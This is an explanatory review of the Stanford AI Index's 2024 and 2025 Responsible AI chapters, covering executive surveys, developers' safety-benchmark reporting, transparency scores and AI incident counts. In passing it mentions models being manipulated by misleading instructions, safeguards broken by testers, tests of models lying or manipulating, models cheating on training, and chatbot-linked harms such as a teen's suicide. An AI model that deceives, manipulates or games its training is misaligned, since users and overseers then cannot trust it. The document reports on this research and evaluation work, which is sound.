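# The Responsible AI Chapters of the Stanford AI Index, 2024 and 2025

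## What are the AI Index's responsible AI chapters, and who wrote them?

The AI Index is a statistical report on artificial intelligence (AI) that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes roughly once a year. Its figures cover research, model performance, investment, regulation, education and public opinion. Some are the Index's own, and many come from partners. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page, the intended readers are policymakers, researchers, journalists, executives and the general public. The project began inside Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence and published its first report in 2017.

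The seventh edition of the AI Index appeared on 15 April 2024 with nine chapters and about 500 pages, according to AIhub's *2024 AI Index report published* (2024). The eighth followed in April 2025, and Campus Technology's *Stanford 2025 AI Index Reveals Surge in Adoption, Investment, and Global Impact* (2025) covered it on the 9th. Chapter 3 of both editions is titled "Responsible AI". HAI was interested in the subject before either chapter appeared. In September 2021, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $78,000 grant to the Index and mentioned its data on AI safety and ethics, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Index* (2021). Even so, the introduction to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) lists "detailed analyses of the responsible AI landscape" among that year's new material.

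Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, wrote the text and analysis of both chapters. Andrew Shi, a Stanford undergraduate, led the count of research papers in both years, and Amelia Hardy, another undergraduate, worked on charts and supplementary analysis in 2024.

### Four dimensions, four kinds of evidence

Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, defines six terms and groups them into four dimensions: privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, security and safety, and fairness. She illustrates them with a hypothetical medical platform that analyses patients' data and recommends treatments. Privacy means that the data stay confidential and that the platform trains on them only in ways patients have consented to. Data governance means procedures that keep the data accurate and secure. The platform is transparent if its makers disclose their data sources and design choices, and if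 doctors and regulators can see how it is running. It is explainable if doctors and patients can learn why it recommended one treatment over another. Security and safety covers cyberattacks, misuse and ordinary error. Fairness means equitable care for patients of every demographic group.

These are very different things to put under one name. For example, a hospital could protect its records perfectly and still run a model that gives worse advice to women than to men.

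*Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025) kept the four dimensions and the medical example from the 2024 chapter but reworded some definitions. The definition of data governance now focuses more on access and licensing. The table's security and safety entry no longer mentions "the potential dangers of advanced AI systems", although such risks come up later in the chapter.

The contents changed more. The 2024 chapter opens with general measures, then covers each dimension in turn, with paper counts, survey answers and some recent research. It closes with a section on elections, because four billion people were due to vote that year. Reuel describes CounterCloud there, which showed that someone could set up an automated disinformation system for about $400. The section also covers the poor performance of deepfake detectors on unfamiliar material and a study that found ChatGPT biased towards the US Democrats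 and Britain's Labour Party.

In 2025 Reuel moved the surveys and the paper counts into their own sections and added a section on policymaking, which consists of a table of nine international initiatives, from the OECD's revised AI principles in May 2024 to an Arab League dialogue in February 2025. The last section now covers both elections and AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. In one study she describes there, even the most safety-optimised agents failed in 23.9% of critical test scenarios. Her claims about elections are more cautious than before, and she notes that many people had expected misinformation to do more damage than it did.

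Apart from these summaries of other people's research, the chapters rest on four kinds of evidence. The Index team read the documents that companies published about their main models to find out which safety tests developers report. The yearly incident totals come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from media reports. The team measured research activity by searching six conferences for papers with certain keywords and checking the results by hand. The evidence on what companies do about risk comes only from surveys in which executives described their own firms. Outsiders can check the first three kinds of evidence against public documents, but they can't check the executives' answers.

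### What companies told the surveyors

Stanford researchers, Reuel among them, ran the first survey with the consultancy Accenture in February and March 2024. They hired a recruitment firm, McGuire Research, received more than 15,897 responses and kept about 1,000 organisations. Each had annual revenue of at least $500 million, and each respondent had some view of the company's decisions on responsible AI. (The organisations came from 20 countries according to the chapter's main text and from 22 according to its appendix.)

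*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) describes the method more fully. The researchers accepted only C-suite respondents (chief executives and other top officers), and the recruitment firm offered respondents incentives. The researchers also concentrated on companies that had identified specific AI risks or expected AI regulation within five years. This is important for interpreting the results, because companies that had never thought about the subject were less likely to be in the sample.

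Respondents chose which of 14 listed risks were relevant to their use of AI. Privacy and data governance came first, at 51%. Fairness was chosen by 34% of European respondents but only 20% of North American ones. Respondents then rated countermeasures for the risks they had chosen, on a scale from "not applied" to "fully operationalized". The six data governance measures included regular data audits and checks on consent. Reuel reports that companies had fully adopted an average of 2.2 of the six. About 90% had fully adopted at least one, and fewer than 0.6% had fully adopted all six. These figures don't distinguish between companies that had partly introduced a measure and those that had done nothing.

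Reuel and colleagues also scored each company on two scales, one for its policies, roles and training and the other for the safeguards working in its AI systems. Nine percent of companies reached the top level on the first scale and 0.8% on the second. The researchers worry that companies may look better prepared than they are.

The second survey is the source of the 2025 chapter's best-known comparison. The Index partnered with McKinsey & Company, another consultancy, which polled 759 business leaders in 2024, in "over 30" countries according to the text and 38 according to the appendix. It asked which AI risks their organisations considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating. Reuel gives both figures in the text for four of the 13 risks:

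| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property infringement | 57% | 38% |
| Organisational reputation | 45% | 29% |
| Explainability | 40% | 31% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 26% |

Between 46% and 55% of respondents reported actively mitigating each of the four most common concerns: cybersecurity, regulatory compliance, privacy and inaccuracy. In every category, fewer companies acted on the risk than recognised it.

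Reuel remarks that mitigation rates drop further for explainability and fairness, which is true of the raw percentages. But the order reverses when mitigation is measured as a share of the companies that considered each risk relevant. Assuming the companies mitigating a risk are among those that called it relevant, about three quarters of the companies concerned about fairness were acting on it, compared with two thirds for intellectual property. The raw rate for fairness seems to be low because most companies did not think the risk applied to them.

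A gap can also exist without neglect, because a company may consider a risk relevant but small and spend its money elsewhere, or expect its supplier to deal with it. In the first Stanford and Accenture survey, 88% of organisations held the developers of the underlying models responsible for generative AI's risks. When the 2025 survey gave respondents two opposing statements on the same question, they split fairly evenly. The wording probably explains part of such a large change in one year.

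When McKinsey asked what stood in the way, respondents named gaps in knowledge and training (51%), a shortage of money or staff (45%) and uncertainty about regulation (40%). Only 16% blamed a lack of executive support, which Reuel finds encouraging. But the respondents were business leaders, who may not be reliable judges of whether leaders are the obstacle.

The chapter also reports the McKinsey figures inconsistently. In its chart, 66% of respondents consider cybersecurity relevant, 63% regulatory compliance and 60% inaccuracy. In its opening highlights, the figures are 60% for cybersecurity, 63% for compliance and 64% for inaccuracy. The chapter's web summary, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), repeats the figures from the highlights, so someone who reads only the summary will take inaccuracy for the top concern, although the chart puts cybersecurity first. The differences are small,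 but anyone quoting these numbers should say which set they are using.

Accenture and Stanford repeated their survey in January and February 2025, with 1,500 organisations and the same revenue threshold. Reuel presents the two surveys as a "longitudinal perspective". Because the 2024 respondents were anonymous and the second sample was 50% larger, it is safer to treat the results as coming from two separate samples than as showing changes within the same companies.

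The largest change is in financial risk, which 12% of organisations considered relevant in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Part of that increase may be an artefact, because Reuel and colleagues, writing about the 2024 data, attach the 12% to "organizational/business" risks, a vaguer label that fewer executives might select. Concern about compliance rose from 29% to 56% and about reliability from 45% to 59%, while concern about harm to society fell from 33% to 26%. Companies' policies on responsible AI had advanced notably by 2025, but safeguards in their systems lagged. Although 64% of respondents leaned towards putting safety before innovation, 58% were exploring AI agents that work with minimal supervision.

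Reuel and colleagues list social-desirability bias (people give the answer that makes them look good), self-selection, non-response and convenience sampling as limitations of their surveys, and they ask for caution in extending the results to other companies. Their surveys exclude businesses with less than $500 million in revenue, though McKinsey's sample included smaller ones. Respondents who want their company to look good would overstate its mitigation at least as much as its concern, so the true gap between the two may well be wider than the reported one. The exact percentages deserve less confidence than the direction of the gap. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) includes the gap in one of its twelve main takeaways, but presents it as a fact about companies without mentioning that the evidence is self-reported.

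### Who had a stake

Accenture and McKinsey both sell advice on AI, and a finding that companies recognise risks but have not dealt with them is good for that business. The paper on the first Accenture survey had seven authors, four of whom worked for Accenture. Reuel was its joint first author, so in the chapters she was reporting partly on her own work. The 2025 chapter thanks six members of McKinsey's team, one of whom also appears as a Stanford graduate researcher on the staff list in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025). None of this is evidence that either firm bent the results, but it is a reason to want the same questions asked by someone with no commercial interest in the answers.

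The chapters also cover work by Stanford researchers. Stanford researchers led the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI developers disclose and features in both chapters. Nestor Maslej, the AI Index's editor in chief, co-wrote the transparency index in 2023. The 2025 chapter presents HELM Safety, a set of safety tests from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, as helping to fill a gap.

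People from AI companies also helped lead the Index, and AI companies helped fund it. A steering committee leads the Index, and in 2024 its co-directors were Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its members included James Manyika of Google, Juan Carlos Niebles of Stanford and Salesforce, and Yoav Shoham of Stanford and AI21 Labs. In 2025 Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California replaced Clark as co-director, but Clark stayed on as a member, as did Manyika, Niebles and Shoham. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) also lists Manyika, with the McKinsey Global Institute as his affiliation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2024) page names Google and OpenAI among that year's supporting partners, along with the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy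 and the data company Quid, but doesn't say how much each gave.

Clark's position is the most delicate, because Stanford HAI credits him as a contributor to the 2024 responsible AI chapter. That chapter compares Anthropic's reporting with its competitors' and reprints an outside leaderboard on which Claude 2 ranked first for trustworthiness. But it also names Anthropic, along with OpenAI and Google, in its main criticism, which is that developers test their models against different benchmarks. HAI printed committee members' employers beside their names in the full report, so a careful reader could see the connection, but someone who downloaded only chapter 3 would find just Reuel's name on the title page.

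In January 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new committee members, all from universities and research institutes. According to Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index*, Clark now has emeritus status, Manyika remains a member, and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce Research, is chair-elect.

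## Do leading developers report the same safety tests, and who cited the finding?

The 2024 chapter's first highlight is that standardised ways of evaluating large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) for responsibility are "seriously lacking". The evidence is a small review that would be easy to repeat. The Index team chose one main model from each of five developers: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. They read the official paper released with each model and noted which academic benchmarks it reported. According to Reuel's appendix, they excluded later results from the developer, results from outsiders, exams written for people (such as the GRE), tests of anything other than text, and the company's internal measures.

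The team recorded the answers in two grids. One has nine capability benchmarks, among them MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The other has five responsible AI benchmarks: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen for toxic language, and BOLD and BBQ for bias. Researchers already knew these five well. In 2023, 369 papers mentioned TruthfulQA and 75 mentioned BBQ, the least cited. Counting the ticks in each column gives these totals:

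| Model (2024 chapter) | Capability benchmarks reported, of 9 | Responsible AI benchmarks reported, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 0 |
| All cells | 35 of 45 (78%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

Three of the five developers reported TruthfulQA, and no other responsible AI benchmark was reported by more than two. Mistral reported none of the responsible AI benchmarks, though it reported every capability benchmark on the list.

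Reuel's highlight goes a little further than this, stating that leading developers "primarily test their models against different responsible AI benchmarks". But if TruthfulQA has three of the nine ticks and no other test has more than two, at least two of the other four tests must have two each. At least three of the five tests were therefore reported by more than one developer. The grid also records only what companies reported, and a company can run a test without publishing the result.

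### The 2025 count

The team repeated the exercise in 2025 with seven models and new lists of tests. Developers again agreed on capability and disagreed on safety:

| Model (2025 chapter) | Capability benchmarks reported, of 6 | Responsible AI benchmarks reported, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 5 | 1 |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | 4 | 0 |
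| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| All cells | 34 of 42 (81%) | 17 of 63 (27%) |

The two grids cover different tests and companies, so the drop from 36% to 27% in a year doesn't show that safety reporting fell. Only BBQ stayed on the responsible AI list. The later grid added HarmBench and StrongREJECT (whether a model refuses harmful requests), Cybench (hacking challenges), WMDP (knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computers), SimpleQA (short factual questions), Toxic WildChat, and two tests of manipulation called MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. It also left out Mistral, added DeepSeek and xAI, and gave OpenAI two columns and every other company one.

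Those two columns hold 12 of the 17 ticks. The other five developers filled 5 of their 45 cells, or 11%. OpenAI also built at least two of the nine tests, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, so the choice of tests probably helped it. The 2025 appendix doesn't say how the team chose the tests or which documents it read, although the 2024 appendix did cover which documents were read.

The capability grid also pools different versions or subsets of a test in one row. One row accepts MMLU, MMLU-Pro or MMMLU, and another accepts GPQA or its "Diamond" subset. Two developers can therefore both get a tick in the same row even though their scores can't be compared. The responsible AI grid has no pooled rows. This difference can't explain a gap as wide as 81% against 27%, but it does mean that Reuel's phrase for the capability side, "clear consensus", is somewhat generous.

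### Why developers agree on mathematics and not on safety

The 2024 chapter gives three possible reasons why developers report different tests. Developers may abandon a test once it is saturated, meaning that most models do well on it. New tests may keep appearing without rules for reporting them, or developers may publish the results that make their models look good.

Saturation can't be the full explanation, because capability tests saturate too. Between the two editions, the team replaced every capability benchmark except MMLU. Developers had moved to the new capability benchmarks more or less together, but they did not do this with safety tests.

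The third explanation, selective reporting, looks more promising. Developers have a commercial reason to publish a high mathematics score but not a middling bias score. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers about why they test for effects on society. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that the company gives bias reasonable consideration but plays it down in the current political climate. Ten interviews can't show how common this is, but they provide some evidence of selective reporting.

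Reuel cautions in 2025 that the empty cells don't mean developers neglect safety testing. Many run their own evaluations, but these are often internal and follow no common standard, so outsiders can't use them to compare models. Third-party evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR examine only some models, and she notes that other researchers can't widely validate their findings. She made a similar point more briefly in 2024, noting that all five developers mentioned internal tests.

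Unfortunately, the 2025 chapter omits the caveat from its highlights. According to the first highlight, evaluating AI systems with responsible AI criteria "is still uncommon". That is a claim about testing, but the body of the chapter supports only a claim about reporting on shared benchmarks.

### Should everyone run the same tests?

A hospital or regulator choosing between two models needs scores on the same scale, which common tests provide. Private tests can also contain errors that outsiders don't notice. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a document in which the developer describes the model and its test results, reports one such error. The company measures refusals with an internal set of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. While testing Grok 4.1, it discovered that the results in its previous model cards covered only the English requests. xAI deserves credit for admitting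 the mistake, but outsiders would have struggled to find it without access to the test.

There is also a good case for fitting tests to each model. A small model that can barely write a working program doesn't need the same hacking evaluation as a frontier model. Fairness is even harder to standardise, and the AI Index's 2026 chapter points out that a measure suited to a hiring tool may make no sense in a clinic. If developers all optimise for one public list of tests, they may also neglect whatever isn't on it.

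Scores on the same test aren't always comparable either. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to trick another into saying a code word. xAI used its own Grok-3-Mini as the victim, and Grok 4.1 never succeeded. A developer that used a model that was easier to trick would get a different score, but both developers would get the same tick for reporting the test.

Fitted testing is not yet a proven replacement for common tests. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) criticizes static benchmarks, but it also says that red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and case-by-case audits "fall woefully short" of allowing systematic assessment. The sensible arrangement is probably a short common list of tests for refusals and resistance to attack, which the 2026 chapter describes as more uniformly applicable, supplemented by fitted tests. A common list would be less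 useful for fairness.

### Outside scorecards and their limits

When developers won't run the same tests, outsiders can run them instead. The 2024 chapter's example is DecodingTrust, a benchmark that combines measures of stereotyping, privacy, machine ethics and resistance to manipulation, among others. Claude 2 led a leaderboard built from it with 84.5, and the next model scored 74.7. GPT-4 scored 69.2, below the older GPT-3.5 at 72.5. Part of the reason, according to Reuel, is that GPT-4 follows instructions more faithfully, including instructions designed to mislead it. A buyer can't tell from a single average whether a model is weak on privacy or on bias.

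In 2025 Reuel turns to HELM Safety and AIR-Bench. HELM Safety, the Stanford suite, runs five tests, including BBQ and HarmBench, on models from nearly all the major developers. Another of the five, XSTest, checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, so a model can't get full marks by refusing everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 0.977 out of 1 and o1 second with 0.976. Of the 28 models in the chart, 13 scored 0.90 or more, so HELM Safety may be close to the saturation she blamed for the trouble with earlier benchmarks.

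AIR-Bench starts from law and company policy. Its makers drew 314 narrow risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 corporate policies, and they measure how often a model refuses requests that fall into them. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) presents this partly as a way to check whether companies' models follow the companies' own rules. Refusal rates ran from 25% for DBRX Instruct to 91% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (Reuel's text mentions 22 models, as the original paper does, but her chart shows 29.)

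A higher refusal rate isn't always better, since a model that refused every request would score 100% and be useless. The results also depend heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.95 on HELM Safety but refused only 45% of AIR-Bench's requests. Reuel goes too far in taking the AIR-Bench results as evidence of "widespread misalignment" between models and regulations such as the EU AI Act, because refusal rates measure only how a model answers prompts, and legal compliance also depends on what the company does.

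*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) checks AIR-Bench against 37 recommended practices. AIR-Bench fully meets 7, partly meets 15 and misses 15. It does well at documenting which risks it covers but poorly at stating how uncertain its scores are. The 2026 chapter reports that on AILuminate, another common safety test, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in normal use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to break its safeguards.

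### Is transparency improving?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which covers disclosure, rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Reuel concluded in 2025 that transparency was improving, but said that much of the rise came from information that developers disclosed in reports to the FMTI team. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, explain that in 2023 the team searched for public information on 10 companies, while in 2024 it asked companies to submit reports and scored the 14 that did. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in the process, so disclosure did increase, partly because the team had asked for it.

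In December 2025 the average score fell to 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This average isn't directly comparable with the previous one either, because the team rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to meet. The team also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies.

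Scores fell less than a year after the 2025 chapter's optimistic account. Changes in the sample can't explain the whole drop, because companies that the team scored in both years also lost points. Meta lost 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Mistral lost 37, but it was one of the six companies whose information the team had to collect itself. Some of these losses must come from the harder indicators, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing some information.

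The FMTI also shows a weakness in counting the tests that companies report. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations of their main models but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, although a model that has seen the answers can score well without being any safer.

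### The 2026 table and larger studies

The 2026 Index kept the same nine responsible AI benchmarks and covered seven new models. Developers filled 36 of 63 capability cells but only 5 of 63 responsible AI cells. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, one was for GPT-5.2, and one was for Mistral 3 Large. Because the list of benchmarks didn't change, the fall from 17 cells to 5 looks more meaningful than the earlier change.

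However, the table contains at least one mistake. It has no ticks for Grok 4.1, and according to the text, only Claude Opus 4.5 reports more than two of the benchmarks. But xAI reported results for WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay in its model card dated 17 November 2025. The true count is therefore at least 8 of 63, and the other columns may contain similar errors.

Nearly all of the fall also comes from OpenAI, whose two models had 12 ticks in 2025 and whose single model has one in 2026. The other developers together went from 5 ticks to 4, or to 7 with Grok 4.1 corrected. The fall looks like the result of a fixed list going out of date, not an industry-wide retreat from safety testing. The Grok 4.1 card also reports MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure, and AgentHarm, which measures whether it will carry out malicious tasks, neither of which is on the Index's list. xAI's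 *Grok 4.5 Model Card* still includes WMDP, but its section on hacking uses CyberGym and HackerBench instead of the earlier card's Cybench.

Larger studies support the general finding. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The paper also supports Reuel's caveat, since a company can publish a great deal about safety and still leave most of the Index's cells empty. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covers red teaming by several outside organisations, biological risk, cybersecurity and deception, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covers the risks of agents and attempts by models to cheat on their training.

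The most thorough evidence comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, of which Reuel is a joint lead author. The researchers collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored each for detail from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly) on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the treatment of data workers. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

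Part of that gap comes from the study's method. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these topics, whereas a developer's report gets a zero for every topic it skips. But the difference held across all seven topics in their statistical model, and the search method is unlikely to have produced all of it.

They also found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs had declined. The decline is clear for environmental costs, where average scores were mostly above 1.4 in 2022 but 0.18 for models released in the third quarter of 2025. It is less clear for bias, where the average fell from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose sharply to 1.09 in the third, based on 11 models.

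The companies also rank differently. Google averaged 1.30 across the seven topics, the highest of the 16 developers in the paper's main comparison, and OpenAI averaged 0.74. In the Index's 2025 grid, OpenAI had 12 ticks and Google one. The Index's list leans towards misuse and security, while the larger study covers social effects, so a claim that one company reports more than another is hard to interpret without the list of topics. Reuel and colleagues also didn't assess the quality of the evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present complete paperwork as proof of rigorous testing, a practice called safetywashing.

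### Who cited the finding

The best-known newspaper to cover the finding was the *New York Times*, in an April 2024 column by Kevin Roose. *The next wave*, DT Next's reprint of the column, cites the Index for the view that poor measurement is among the biggest challenges facing AI researchers. It also quotes Maslej, the Index's editor in chief, saying that the lack of standard evaluation makes it hard to compare models' limitations and risks.

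Maslej's point matches the chapter, but Roose uses it in a broader argument about AI measurement, including how capabilities are measured. The chapter found that developers largely agreed on capability tests but disagreed on responsible AI tests. The passage on the Index leaves out that contrast and the fact that all five developers mentioned internal testing.

Among researchers, Reuel and colleagues cite both editions cautiously in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* One of the paper's lead authors also wrote the Index chapters. The paper lists the 2024 Index under "anecdotal evidence" that reporting on social impact is fragmented, and it cites the 2025 edition for gaps on selected topics. It keeps to what developers report and does not claim that they fail to test.

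The Index's 2026 chapter also cites the finding, saying that the two earlier editions found a gap in how consistently developers evaluate their models. This wording again does not separate testing from reporting. The chapter's highlights are more careful than those of 2025 and describe only the reporting as sparse. The body repeats that developers do run internal evaluations, red teaming and alignment tests, but rarely disclose them in a form that outsiders can compare.

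## What does the rising count of AI incidents show, and how was it quoted?

Safety tests measure how a model behaves under test conditions. The chapters track what happens once people use AI mostly through the yearly total of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Stanford HAI's 2024 chapter reported 123 incidents for 2023, up 32.3% on the year before. The 2025 chapter reported 233 for 2024, up 56.4%, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 for 2025. Reported incidents have clearly increased, but the percentages are much less reliable than they look, and these totals can't show whether AI has become more dangerous to use.

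### How a news story becomes an incident

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, meaning a source document such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. An editor then decides whether the report describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" involving an AI system.

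The editors have to identify a specific event and ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A chatbot's false answer normally counts as an incident only if someone relies on it, as when a lawyer files a court document containing invented cases. A near harm counts when something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that was moving dangerously. Deliberate misuse counts too, so a deepfake scam is an incident even if the software worked as designed. The editors record allegations without investigating whether each one is true.

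They also decide whether the event is new. A later article, lawsuit or official inquiry about the same event goes under the existing incident number, so heavy coverage of one story doesn't inflate the count by itself. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

Editors must judge where one event ends and another begins. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe difficult cases in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal has a single entry, although the authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and the government resigned over it. A US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents also has one entry, and so does a deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the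 wife of Ukraine's president. Under the 2026 guide, editors may give a disinformation campaign one entry and a notable episode within it another.

Very few people make these decisions. The AI Incident Database's *About* page names two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, and credits Atherton with contributing 902 new incidents, followed by anonymous contributors with 156. By late September 2026 the numbering on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page had reached 1697, so Atherton had contributed more than half of the collection. The yearly total therefore depends partly on how much time Atherton has to add incidents.

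The count also depends on funding. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, describes a tight budget and rising costs, and invites companies that sell AI governance and compliance services to become sponsors. The benefits include "direct input into the development of the database". Incidents are good for these companies' business, so the Collaborative should keep sponsors out of decisions about what counts as an incident.

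### A total that keeps growing

Editors date an incident by when the harm happened, if they can establish that, rather than by when they entered it, so the counts for past years keep growing. For example, the 2025 chapter reports 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than the year before, which implies about 149 in 2023 (233 divided by 1.564). The 2024 chapter had given 123 for 2023, and measured against that, the rise would have been 89%.

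Reuel (2025) warns in a footnote to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* that the database updates its totals, including those for earlier years. She doesn't mention that the update changed the base of her headline percentage.

The original figure of 123 incidents in 2023 was a very early count. Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, got the same total from data it downloaded on 16 January 2024, with 54, 33, 14 and 22 incidents in the four quarters. The count probably fell late in the year because the AI Incident Database's editors hadn't yet added all the incidents, though Surfshark suggested that companies were starting to prevent them. In February 2024 the database added a Waymo collision from the previous December, and about a year later it added the case of a Dutch motorist whom an AI camera had allegedly fined by mistake in October 2023.

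The total for 2024 also grew. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) found 265 incidents for that year in July 2025. The 2026 edition still compares its count of 362 for 2025 with the old figure of 233 for 2024, a rise of 55%. Against 265 the rise would be 37%, although that comparison is uneven because there had been less time to add incidents from 2025.

The fairest simple method is to compare each year's first published count:

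| Year of incidents | First count in the Index | Later count | Rise between first counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 123 | about 149 (implied by the 2025 chapter) | |
| 2024 | 233 | 265 (The National, July 2025) | 89% |
| 2025 | 362 | | 55% |

On this basis, growth slowed in 2025. A reader who compares the published 56.4% with the 55% from the 2026 edition would think growth had held steady.

None of these totals is final, because the editors can add incidents from past years. In September 2026 they added a 2022 case in which a Kansas police lieutenant used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, and a 2024 knife attack in Zürich that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. Counts of the same year made at around the same time can also differ. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews found 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database, 16 fewer than the Index. It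 therefore helps to quote a yearly total with the date it was taken.

### Why the count rose

A rise in the count could mean that people are using more AI, that each use does more harm, that journalists are paying more attention or that the editors are collecting more of what journalists write. Reuel mentions wider use and greater awareness in both chapters, and in 2024 she adds that earlier incidents may have been underreported. She doesn't claim that AI is causing more harm per use.

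The best evidence of a real change is the mix of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify every incident in the AIID, shows that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share between 2021 and 2025. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. If the count had risen only because the editors worked harder, every category should have grown at roughly the same rate. This isn't conclusive, because journalists may also have become especially interested in deepfakes, but it would be surprising if cheap tools for faking a person's voice had led to no additional fraud.

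Press attention can raise or lower the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, points out that because public interest grows with AI use, some of the apparent link between use and incidents is spurious. But as AI becomes routine, each mishap may attract less coverage. The researchers suspect that underreporting is by far the larger effect.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. A chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral passes these filters easily, but most slow harms don't. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a child's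 growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone would report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large AI companies in the English-speaking world.

The true number of incidents is therefore almost certainly higher than the count, as Reuel says. The growth rate would still be right if the database recorded the same fraction of incidents every year, but nobody knows what that fraction is, or whether it was the same in 2023 as in 2025.

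### Why a count is not a rate

The count of AI incidents does not account for how much AI is used. Aviation deaths, by contrast, can be measured against the miles passengers travel, and the AI Incident Database's page on its criteria mentions that this rate has fallen 81-fold since 1970. Without the miles, a year could look more dangerous just because people flew more.

The same arithmetic applies to the 56.4% increase. Incidents per use would have fallen by about 22% if the use of AI had doubled in 2024, but risen by about 25% if use had grown by only a quarter. The count is compatible with both, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

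It is hard to find one measure of AI use to compare incident counts against, because the incidents have so little in common. Miles driven would suit self-driving cars and conversations would suit chatbots, but neither applies to wrongful arrests. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes a separate measure for each type of system, which seems better than looking for one rate for all of AI. Its demonstration model also corrects for late reporting and uses Google search trends to separate changes in public attention from changes in risk.

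The count also gives every incident the same weight. In one example from the 2025 chapter, a shop's facial recognition system wrongly identified a British woman as a shoplifter, and staff searched her and banned her from the stores that used the system. Another example is a lawsuit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had talked at length with a Character.AI chatbot. The total could rise in a year with more wrongful bans but fewer deaths.

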